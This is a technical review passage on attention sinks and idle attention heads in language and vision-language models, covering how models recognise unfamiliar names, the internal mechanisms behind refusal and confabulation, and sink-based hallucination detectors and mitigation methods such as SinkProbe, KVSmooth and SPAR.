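The most direct evidence on forced output comes from experiments that remove only what idle heads write. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in models with ordinary attention, so each head kept its attention pattern but wrote nothing from the sink. The loss of performance was negligible. Guo and colleagues' test on Wikipedia and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' tests on MMLU are consistent with this. On the measures used, the output of these idle heads neither helped nor hurt performance much.

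The last of these results could still include a small benefit, however. If idle heads add noise, zeroing them should raise accuracy, but checking only that accuracy stays within 1% of the original doesn't distinguish a slight gain from no change.

The researchers' selection method is also a problem, because the output criterion picks the heads with the shortest outputs, which are closest to contributing nothing. The conjecture is more about heads that find nothing relevant and still write a long vector of irrelevant content. The criterion would miss these heads because their outputs are long. Finding them would require zeroing heads with long outputs and looking for cases where predictions improve.

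Removing a head's output after training can miss another problem. Later layers have learned to work with what the heads usually write, and may use some of their capacity to cancel it. Zeroing the output wouldn't free that capacity. A model that could silence its heads from the start of training might use the capacity better, but Wang measured only a small gain from sink logits, which suggests that the problem is minor for ordinary text, at least in small models.

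These results don't show how removing heads affects the model's confidence. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured accuracy, and Wu and colleagues measured retrieval and the correctness of answers, but neither group measured calibration. In the earlier example of two heads that support the same answer, removing one leaves the answer unchanged but lowers its probability from 95% to 73%. Over many such questions, accuracy would stay the same while calibration could get much better or much worse.

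Guo and colleagues came somewhat closer, because they measured loss. Zeroing the head they studied barely changed the loss on Wikipedia text, so the model's probabilities for the correct tokens can't have changed much on average. But this result covers only one head, and an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about hard factual questions.

Testing calibration directly would take little extra work, because an MMLU evaluation already computes a probability for each of the four answer letters. Researchers could compare calibration error between the runs with and without the idle heads. Repeating the comparison on questions with no correct option would show whether the idle heads had been making the model overconfident.

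## How models recognise what they do not know

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token when a model invented an answer about a document. When a model answers from memory, heads with a similar job extract facts from the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that these heads attend less to a name the model doesn't recognise. They also found a familiarity signal earlier in the model that influences both the heads' attention and whether the model declines to answer.

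### Directions for familiar and unfamiliar names

To find the signal, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates the state *x* at one position of the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here *dⱼ* is one direction, *aⱼ* is how strongly it is active, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises the network for each direction it uses, so nearly all are inactive at any given position. The active ones often match something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

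Ferrando and colleagues prompted Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about roughly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. For each direction, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A direction active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They ranked each direction by its worst score across the four types of name, to avoid directions that worked only for, say, films.

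In the model with 2 billion parameters, the best known-entity direction is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the best unknown-entity direction is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Directions that separated known from unknown entities well were most common in the middle layers.

The signal is far from perfect. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity direction was active for 53% of titles in the 2B model, 55% in the 9B model and 76% in Llama 3.1-8B. The known-entity direction was active for 6%, 22% and 13% of titles, respectively. Some titles may have occurred in the training text for other reasons. The directions' activity had almost no correlation with how predictable a token was, so they don't simply track rare strings of letters.

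### Turning refusals up and down

The autoencoders came from the pretrained models, before any training to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues tested the directions on the instruction-tuned versions by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's state as it runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

In a test of 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity direction made the 2B model decline almost all of them. Editing the model's matrices so that no layer could write in that direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, to a question that the unmodified model had declined. Later training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a familiarity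 signal that the model already had.

The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1-8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals at all. The added vector was also very large, about twice as long as the state when α was between 400 and 550. Later layers rescale their input to a standard size, so if the vector is perpendicular to the state, the original information reaches them at about 45% of its normal strength. A model might then decline to answer partly because the vector has weakened the information from the prompt.

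The effect can be uneven. In one published example, the unsteered 2B model answered "Berlin" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. At a steering strength of 200 it declined to answer, but at 500, which is within the range used for the main test, it called him a professional soccer player.

*Does the Model Use the Feature?*, a 2026 audit, distinguishes whether one of these directions can steer a model from whether the model relies on it when nobody interferes. The matrix edit is better evidence for reliance than the large pushes, because it removes something the model normally writes.

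### Heads that attend less to an unfamiliar name

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) showed that early layers gather information about a person or place at the last token of the name, and attention heads in later layers then move the requested attribute to the end of the prompt. When the last position in the prompt could not attend to the name, the attention layers extracted the attribute much less often.

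Ferrando and colleagues found such heads in Gemma 2 by copying internal states from a prompt with a known name into one with an unknown name and checking which copies restored the right answer. Two heads in the 2B model, in layers 18 and 20, mattered for all four types of name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer 18 head promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". Both heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones.

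Something else that distinguishes famous names from obscure ones could have caused that difference, so the researchers also steered the model's state at the name. Strengthening the unknown-entity direction lowered attention to a known name, and strengthening the known-entity direction raised attention to an unknown one. They compared each result with steering along ten random directions from the same autoencoder. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the expected change in attention, averaged over later heads, was significantly larger than the change from the random direction.

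| Model | Known-entity direction raised attention | Unknown-entity direction lowered attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7 | 10 |

The 9B model's second-best unknown-entity direction did better, with nine out of ten.

When a head attends less to a name, it must attend more to other positions, but Ferrando and colleagues measured only attention to the name. If the attention shifts to a sink, where spare attention usually goes, an ordinary softmax model probably already has heads that contribute almost nothing when knowledge is missing. If it shifts to other words in the question, the heads may write irrelevant content into the residual stream, as the conjecture's second link requires. Measuring where the two heads attend on unknown names, and how large their output vectors are, would show which happens in this model.

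In either case, the heads withdraw as a result of the model's recognition of the name. Their withdrawal also doesn't seem to be enough to make the model refuse. The comparisons in the table steered the Gemma models at a strength of only 100, and at that strength the 2B model still gave Barnhorst a birthplace, though it named only Germany. The main refusal test also steered the tokens after the question, where the direction might promote a refusal without changing attention to the name.

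*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that usually attend strongly to the preceding token but attend to it less when the model writes something false. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama 3.1-8B said he was holding a falcon, when he was holding gloves and a dagger. One head's attention to the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon".

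Attention to the last two tokens differed substantially between right and wrong answers, with almost no difference for the four tokens before them. The lost attention could have gone to a sink further back or to the question. As with the retrieval heads, this is only a correlation.

### Refusing by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how internal features, which are also directions, strengthen or suppress one another, using a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user makes a request. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for familiar people and topics suppress it.

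On this account, refusal is the default and familiarity switches it off. Haiku answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it replied with an apology and an explanation that it could find no record of him. When the researchers activated the familiarity features during the Batkin question, the model answered with an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

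The same pathway can produce wrong answers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several familiarity features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Inhibiting the familiarity features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

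In this explanation of confabulation, the model recognises a name, the recognition blocks a refusal, and the model then gives a plausible answer. None of these steps requires noise from idle heads, so the explanation competes with the conjecture's third link. Such noise could conceivably activate a familiarity feature by mistake, but the experiments did not test that.

The evidence comes from a few prompts, and the interventions had to be strong to have an effect. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, so the account is incomplete. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't show whether the heads that retrieve facts stopped contributing.

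Recognising a name is only a rough guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about the entity named. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) notes that models also give false answers about familiar entities. It finds directions that distinguish facts the model will recall correctly from those it will get wrong, and these directions are active before the model writes its answer. The signal improves with training and model size.

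### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model can have a familiarity signal and still claim to know a name it does not know. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 to answer yes or no to whether it was sure it knew a given entity. Even for unknown entities, "Yes" scored higher than "No". Strengthening the unknown-entity direction on known entities moved the answer towards "No". Strengthening the known-entity direction on unknown entities moved it slightly further towards "Yes".

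Newer models seem to make the same mistake less often, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of made-up names.

Such failures may occur partly because the direction that best detects missing knowledge differs from the one that best produces a refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20 between the two in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, or an angle of about 80 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the detection and refusal directions are weakly related. Most of the experiments used only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

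*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested how closely models' refusals match gaps in their knowledge, using 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about recent events, and nearly all the recent-event questions named a year. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure facts and got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor. The model had apparently learned to decline questions that mention recent dates rather than questions it could not answer.

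Kazei also steered Qwen towards refusal. Adding a steering vector no longer than the internal state itself made most confabulations begin like refusals, usually with the word "As". Only about a third of these became actual refusals, and in the rest the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without steering, produced the same proportion. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations but left correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how the response opens without changing what the model knows.

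Kazei found no separate feature for confabulation in Qwen, and suggests that the ordinary answering process produces confabulations when a fact is missing. That is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's account of Haiku, in which refusal is the default. Both accounts could be right, because developers train their models to decline in different ways.

Training may also explain differences in how well a model's internal state predicts whether its answer will be right. On two sets of trivia questions, a classifier given Llama 3.2-3B's internal state beat the best classifier given only the question by 21 to 25 percentage points. The advantage was far smaller for Qwen and hardly changed with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Kazei notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had answered confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such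 step. The comparison covers only three model families, so it is weak evidence that training explains the difference.

### Refusals for different reasons

Steering towards refusal also works in other models, but the steering direction is not specific to missing knowledge. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions that differed only in the name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. They calculated a direction by averaging the difference between the model's states on 64 such pairs. Adding it in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B raised refusals on fictional names and subtracting it lowered them, while random directions had no effect.

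Adding the direction also made the model decline more questions that it should have answered. Directions derived from ambiguous questions and from harmful requests also affected refusals about fictional names, and vice versa. An increase in refusals after steering is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at detecting gaps in its knowledge, since it may only have become more inclined to decline.

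In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between the directions for missing knowledge and for safety in six models. The two directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. A part specific to missing knowledge became prominent only in the last layers. Switching off the ten heads that contributed most to this part reduced it much more than switching off random heads.

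These heads actively contribute to a reply such as "I don't know", so silencing them would remove part of the signal for it. Son and colleagues measured the size of that signal after removing the heads, but not whether the model still declined. They also kept only questions on which all six models behaved correctly, so their results describe successful refusals, not cases where a model confabulates.

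### Heads that favour answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at cases where models should decline but often don't. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions with no definite answer and on questions whose supporting text was missing. Before a model writes anything, they take the highest score of any token that would start an answer and subtract the highest score of any token that would start a refusal:

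$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. In one unanswerable example, Δ was 3.25, which made the leading answer token about 26 times as probable as the leading refusal token. The sign of Δ correctly predicted whether the model would answer or refuse in 97.6% of cases.

Δ is approximately the sum of separate contributions from all the heads and feed-forward layers. To find which of these components mattered, the researchers gave each one an adjustable multiplier and trained the multipliers to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then added pressure to open or close all the multipliers, and for a median of 5% of the components, the multipliers did not move as pushed.

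Some of these components make the model more likely to answer, while others, which tend to act in later layers, make it more likely to abstain. The next table shows the average error rates after the researchers strengthened each group by up to three times.

| Change | Leaned towards answering an unanswerable question | Leaned towards declining an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
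| Strengthen components that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Strengthen components that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Strengthening either group reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signals for abstaining are present but often appear too late and too weakly to reverse the tendency to answer.

Removing components is a closer test of what happens when they contribute nothing. When the components that favour answering were removed, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% flipped the other way. If these components were causing unjustified answers, removing them should have made the model decline more often. The opposite happened because the components were selected for contributing differently to answerable and unanswerable questions, so they also help the model tell the two apart. Without them, it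 became much worse at doing so.

Removing the components that favour abstaining also produced more flips towards answering, 17.1% against 7.8%. So removing either group made the models less likely to decline, the opposite of what a simple version of the conjecture predicts. But these figures depend on the first token, and Kazei's steered model often began a refusal and then answered anyway. The 97.6% agreement came from unmodified models and may not hold after components are removed.

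The separate contributions also contained information that their sum did not. A small classifier given each contribution separately made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and it wrongly declined far fewer answerable questions. These results concern questions that lack an answer or a necessary document. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented birthday for a real composer.

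## Attention sinks as predictors of hallucination

Attention weights can help to identify wrong answers even without any information about what the heads write. A link between attention sinks and hallucination could mean three different things:

- Sinks predict errors.
- Changing sinks changes how many errors a model makes.
- Models make errors because their heads lack a direct way to abstain.

The conjecture about silent heads depends on the claim about abstention, but sinks could predict errors even if that claim is false. For example, if the heads that Ferrando and colleagues studied attend to sinks instead of unfamiliar names, sinks will predict wrong answers even if they don't cause them.

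### A detector built from sink scores

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe a detector called SinkProbe, which they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. For each head, they give every token a sink score, the average attention it receives from itself and all later tokens. With positions numbered from 0 to *T* − 1, the score of token *j* is

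$$S_j = \frac{1}{T-j} \sum_{i=j}^{T-1} a_{ij}$$

If the first of four tokens receives weights of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is 0.85.

SinkProbe keeps the *k* highest scores from each head and joins them into one list. Llama 3.2-3B has 672 heads, so a *k* of 10 gives 6,720 numbers. A logistic regression then adds up these numbers with learned weights and converts the total into an estimated probability that the answer is wrong.

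Binkowski and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets of factual questions and mathematics problems. A program checked the answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-4.1 compared the other answers with reference answers. Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, test factual knowledge without giving the model a document, so the results cover confabulation as well as other errors.

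The measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows some of SinkProbe's better and worse results against six other detectors that use attention weights.

| Model | Dataset | SinkProbe | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | HaluEvalQA | 0.890 | 0.881 |
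| Llama 3.1-8B | UMWP | 0.879 | 0.838 |
| Mistral-Nemo | TriviaQA | 0.878 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | NQ-Open | 0.758 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Nemo | GSM8K | 0.811 | 0.841 |
| Phi-3.5 | TruthfulQA | 0.761 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | UMWP | 0.757 | 0.809 |

SinkProbe came first in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Nearly all of these wins were by less than 2%, while three of the five losses were by more than 3%. The researchers reported each result at the best of nine values of *k*, which slightly favours SinkProbe over detectors with no such setting.

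The small margins make sense if, as Binkowski and colleagues argue, the detectors measure related things. LLM-Check (2024) averages the logarithm of each token's attention to itself, which falls when later tokens attend to a sink instead of themselves. Lookback Lens (2024) compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer so far. TOHA (2025) treats the attention weights as a network and measures how closely the answer connects to the prompt. Sinks can provide many of the short connections in that network.

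The relationship is exact for LapEigval, an earlier detector by the same group that uses the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the attention weights. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the matrix is triangular and its eigenvalues are the entries on its diagonal. Each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus the token's attention to itself. SinkProbe beat LapEigval in all but two of the 28 comparisons, so some of SinkProbe's advantage apparently comes from how strongly tokens attend to themselves, which has little to do with sinks.

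### Sinks that write something

SinkProbe's input can't distinguish silent sinks from broadcast sinks, so Binkowski and colleagues measured the head outputs associated with the tokens that mattered most to the classifier. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2-3B, the length of these outputs differed most between wrong and right answers in roughly the same layers that mattered most to the classifier. They conclude that the signal lies mainly in sinks with large value norms, which are not silent. This evidence is indirect because it compares whole layers, and the pattern did not hold in all of them.

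If the conclusion is right, the heads that help to predict a wrong answer are writing a good deal into the residual stream. That fits the conjecture's second link, that heads add irrelevant material, better than inactive heads would. But it doesn't show that the material is irrelevant, or that the answer would have been right without it. Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads were probably inactive when a model invented an answer, so errors can also occur when heads add little.

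The sinks' positions also weaken the case for blaming hallucination on heads having no way to abstain. The highest-ranked sink was almost always in the prompt and was typically the start marker, which usually has a small value. Lower-ranked sinks fell increasingly in the generated answer, especially on GSM8K, and were mostly whitespace, punctuation and answer-format markers. Detection improved markedly as *k* rose from 2 to 5, so these lower-ranked sinks help to detect hallucination. But a head that attends to one of them could have contributed almost nothing by attending to the start marker instead, so something other than the lack of a silent option must explain why it didn't.

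SinkProbe also uses "sink" loosely. It takes the top *k* tokens however little attention they receive, and the last token's score is its attention to itself. The classifier can give a sink score a positive or a negative weight, so a high AUROC does not mean that more attention to sinks goes with more errors. The analysis of which layers matter doesn't show the direction either, because it adds up the weights' absolute values.

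Binkowski and colleagues warn that sink scores correlate with hallucinations but do not establish that sinks cause them. They propose testing for causation by removing heads or by penalizing large attention outputs during training. The lay summary of *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* makes a stronger claim, describing attention as getting trapped on specific words "right before a model hallucinates". A score averaged over the whole text, including the finished answer, can't establish that this happens before the hallucination.

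SinkProbe also provides little evidence about answer-level abstention. It excluded responses that ran too long or contained no explicit answer, which removed about a quarter of Llama 3.1-8B's responses on HaluEvalQA. A developer could use the detector to withhold doubtful answers, but the abstention would then come from a separate classifier rather than from the model itself.

### Answer length as a rival predictor

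A hallucination detector may score well partly because it measures answer length. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, and a model may write more when it lacks the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple rules based on answer length often matched or beat sophisticated detectors on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD.

Part of the problem was a common labelling method that measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. A long correct answer can fail that test. When the researchers used a language model to judge the answers instead, one detector's AUROC on NQ-Open fell from 0.852 to 0.584. SinkProbe's labels avoid this flaw, but length may still predict real errors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that describe chest X-rays, a classifier that used only response length reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence and other features raised it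 only to 0.858.

Sink scores could also reflect answer length, because a longer answer adds tokens that compete for attention and for places in the top *k*. Binkowski and colleagues did not include a detector based on length alone in their comparison. Comparing answers of similar length would be one way to check, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does for a different detector. When the responses were sorted by length and split into quarters, that detector's AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980 in each quarter, so length alone could not explain its performance.

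### Changing attention while a model describes an image

Researchers have to change sinks to find out whether sinks affect errors. Most such experiments use vision-language models, which process images as well as text, because captions are easy to check against images. The usual benchmark is CHAIR, which compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the image. CHAIR_S is the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object, and CHAIR_I is the percentage of object mentions that are false. These errors are contextual hallucinations, since the image contains the right information.

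Muting a head comes close to a direct test of whether contributing nothing helps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, muted 15% of the heads in each layer of LLaVA as it wrote captions. Muting the heads that attended most to the image roughly doubled the hallucination rate. Muting those that attended least reduced it, but the captions became shorter and their F1 score fell. F1 combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

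Their own method, D-LEAF, leaves heads active. When a layer's attention to the image is unusually diffuse, D-LEAF blends the attention weights of the weakest heads with those of the head that attends most to the image. Any benefit therefore comes from changing where the heads attend rather than from silencing them.

*SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) uses sinks as cues for when to intervene. It reports that 88.4% of hallucinations occurred within five steps after a "sink token". But it defines sink tokens as a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions, without measuring how much attention each one receives. Such tokens are common, and if one occurred every seven tokens, five of the six tokens between each pair, or 83%, would fall within five steps after one by chance. Correctly described objects might follow sink tokens just as often as hallucinations do.

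At each listed token, SAGE compares the parts of the image the model is attending to with the parts that most influenced the words it just wrote. It sharpens the attention if the two overlap well and broadens it otherwise. Intervening every ten tokens worked much worse, giving a CHAIR_S of 39.4 on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 21.3 at the listed tokens. The timing evidently matters, perhaps because phrase boundaries are good places to intervene whether or not they are sinks. Shukla and Kira acknowledge that the method is less suitable for short answers, which may contain none of these tokens. It would therefore do little for a question about a composer's birthday.

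Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KVSmooth*, change what later tokens read. After the model processes a new token, their method replaces its key and value with a blend of its own and the previous token's:

$$\hat k_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,k_t + \lambda_t\, k_{t-1}, \qquad \hat v_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,v_t + \lambda_t\, v_{t-1}$$

The blending is strongest for tokens that spread their own attention widely. The researchers expect these tokens to become sinks, and they support this with a cosine similarity of about 0.79 between how widely tokens spread their attention and how much they receive. This is weak evidence unless the researchers subtracted the averages first, because both quantities are positive. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

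In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) selected 32 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads. These heads attended less to the image around false objects, and removing them changed the probability of the false words. The researchers retrained only those heads and penalised object words whenever the heads attended weakly to the image.

| Method | CHAIR_S without it | CHAIR_S with it | Cost |
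|---|---|---|---|
| D-LEAF | 47.1 | 23.4 | 8% lower speed |
| SAGE | 25.7 (best rival method) | 21.3 | 10.8% more decoding time |
| KVSmooth | 41.8 | 18.2 | 7% more time per caption |
| Sandhu and colleagues | 37.0 | 23.0 | Extra training, and captions half as long |

All these results are for LLaVA models, but the studies used different images and length limits, so the rows are not directly comparable. SAGE's main comparison has no result for an unmodified model.

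### When shorter captions look more truthful

Yang and colleagues hypothesise that muting heads indiscriminately across all layers reduces hallucinations but biases the model towards shorter outputs. Shorter outputs can lower CHAIR_S by themselves. If each object a model mentions has a 10% chance of being absent from the image, a caption with eight objects has a 57% chance of including at least one absent object, and a caption with four has a 34% chance. An intervention that only shortened captions would therefore seem to prevent many hallucinations, even though each mention would be as unreliable as before.

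CHAIR_I would not change in that example, but in practice it also rises with caption length. In Sandhu and colleagues' unmodified model, it was 10.7% with captions of up to 64 tokens and 17.9% with captions of up to 128. This is probably because, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues found, the scores of objects in the image fall as a caption goes on, while those of hallucinated objects rise.

Sandhu and colleagues' full method cut the average caption from 61 words to 30, and the share of present objects that captions mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. They had retrained the heads to prefer human-written captions, which are shorter than LLaVA's. The choice of heads still mattered. On the same images, retraining the selected heads reduced CHAIR_S to 10.0, while retraining random heads from the same layers in the same way left it at 40.0, about the same as for the unmodified model.

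They also limited the number of tokens, but their captions were still shorter than the unmodified model's at every limit. Comparing captions across different limits gives a closer match in length.

| Model and token limit | Average words | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, 128 tokens | 84.2 | 51.3 | 17.9 |
| Unmodified, 64 tokens | 49.5 | 28.0 | 10.7 |
| Full method, 128 tokens | 43.7 | 21.5 | 9.2 |

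Cutting the unmodified model off at 64 tokens reduces CHAIR_S by more than three-quarters as much as the full method does. The rest of the reduction may be a real improvement, though the captions in the last row are still about six words shorter. The penalty on object words, used without retraining, barely changed caption length. It reduced CHAIR_S from 37.0 to 31.0, but the fall in CHAIR_I, from 15.6 to 14.1, could be due to chance.

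Caption length may also help explain conflicting results for SPIN, an earlier method that mutes the heads attending least to the image. Yang and colleagues, who allowed up to 512 tokens, found that SPIN reduced LLaVA's CHAIR_S from 47.1 to 29.0. Sandhu and colleagues found that the score rose slightly with a limit of 64 tokens, from 28.0 to 30.3. With a limit of 128 tokens, the score fell from 51.3 to 47.5, while captions shrank from 84 words to 78.

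KVSmooth is harder to explain this way. On LLaVA-1.5 its F1 rose from 77.5 to 79.2, so captions became more accurate without omitting many real objects. The published timings imply that captions averaged about 105 tokens with smoothing and 108 without. The results were less consistent on other models. On AMBER, another captioning benchmark, smoothing reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's responses with a hallucination from 65.3% to 39.6% but raised the share of its object mentions that were false from 15.3% to 17.8%.

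KVSmooth is therefore the best evidence here that changing how later tokens use earlier ones can affect errors. It also suggests that the values matter. Smoothing only the keys, which affects where heads attend, gave a CHAIR_S of 35.6 on LLaVA-1.5, while smoothing the values as well reduced it to 18.2. This fits Binkowski and colleagues' finding about sinks with large value norms. But KVSmooth changes nearly every new token, including many that are not sinks, and it makes values more alike without making any of them zero.

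### Blaming the rule that weights sum to one

Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, come closest to stating the conjecture for vision-language models. They argue that softmax forces text tokens to attend to parts of the image even when nothing there is relevant. In their account, the resulting attention pattern is much the same for every question and hides the useful signal, so the model relies on what usually appears in text.

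Their method, SPAR, estimates the fixed pattern by averaging the attention that all text tokens give to each part of the image. In the first two layers, it subtracts this pattern and then restores some of the removed weight to the parts that remain. It restores more weight when the remaining attention is focused more sharply on one place. For example, if a head gave 40% of its weight to the image, the subtraction removed 30 points, and SPAR restored half of that, the image would receive 25% and the other 15 points would not be assigned to anything. As published, the formula therefore lets heads partly abstain.

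On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, SPAR raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 85.2%. The model answered "yes" less often. It confirmed 85.7% of the objects that were present, down from 90.4%, but a larger share of its "yes" answers were right. CHAIR_S fell from 55.0 to 49.0, and the time per question hardly changed.

The researchers also tested whether the model kept a correct answer when a user wrongly contradicted it. Accuracy rose from 24.7% to 41.7%, but only to 33.9% without the step that restores weight. That step seems to account for much of the benefit, which suggests that redirecting attention to the right part of the image matters more than letting heads contribute less.

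These experiments don't show whether the sum-to-one rule itself causes hallucination. SPAR removes a pattern, redirects attention and relaxes the rule at once, and Jiao and colleagues did not compare models that differ only in whether the weights must sum to one. D-LEAF and KVSmooth keep the rule, yet each reduced hallucination on LLaVA by half or more. A model can therefore make far fewer of these errors while its heads still lack a direct way to abstain.

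## Released models with and without built-in head abstention

If silent heads were enough to make a model decline questions it cannot answer, a model with a built-in way to silence its heads should decline such questions often. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released for public download in August 2025, allow a direct check because they have sink logits and OpenAI published how often they give wrong answers from memory.

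### Attention to nothing in gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion are active for any one token. It says that a learned bias in each head's softmax lets the head "pay no attention to any tokens". This bias is the sink logit that Wang later tested in small models. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so it has only 2,304 sink logits. Half the layers let a token attend only to a window of 128 recent tokens, and the rest let it attend to the whole text so far.

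Wang measured how much the smaller model uses this option, on eight passages of Wikipedia text with 1,024 tokens each.

| Layers in gpt-oss-20b | Share of attention on the phantom key | First token's share of the rest | First token's value norm, relative to typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with a window | 48% | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| 12 without a window | 34% | 6.4% | 1.31 |

The phantom key's value is zero, so heads pass on what they read at an average of 52% of full strength in the windowed layers and 66% in the others. The model clearly uses the mechanism a great deal, but these averages over heads and positions don't show how many heads are nearly silent at any moment.

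It also has little need for an ordinary sink. A head that spread its remaining attention evenly over the tokens within reach would give the first token about 0.5% in a windowed layer and 0.7% in a layer without a window. The windowed layers give it less. Six of the layers without a window give it 9% to 17%, but its value vector there is 1.1 to 2.9 times as long as a typical one, so attending to it does not leave a head's output near zero. Wang concludes that these layers read the first token as content.

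Wang also repeated the noise experiment on six released models from the Pythia family, which use ordinary attention. In the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, corrupting the shortest quarter of the value vectors at a dose of 0.4 raised the loss by 0.78 nats when the added vectors came from other texts, and by 0.26 nats when they were random vectors of the same length. Irrelevant content therefore harms released models too. But there is no matching result for gpt-oss, so we can't tell from this experiment whether sink logits protect a model of that size.

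### How often gpt-oss declines

OpenAI tested both models on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions with short answers, and on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. The models had to answer from memory, without browsing the internet. The model card reports the shares of right and wrong answers for both models and for o4-mini, an earlier, closed OpenAI model. The last two columns are calculated from those shares.

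| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 94% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 98% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% | 98% |
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 70% |
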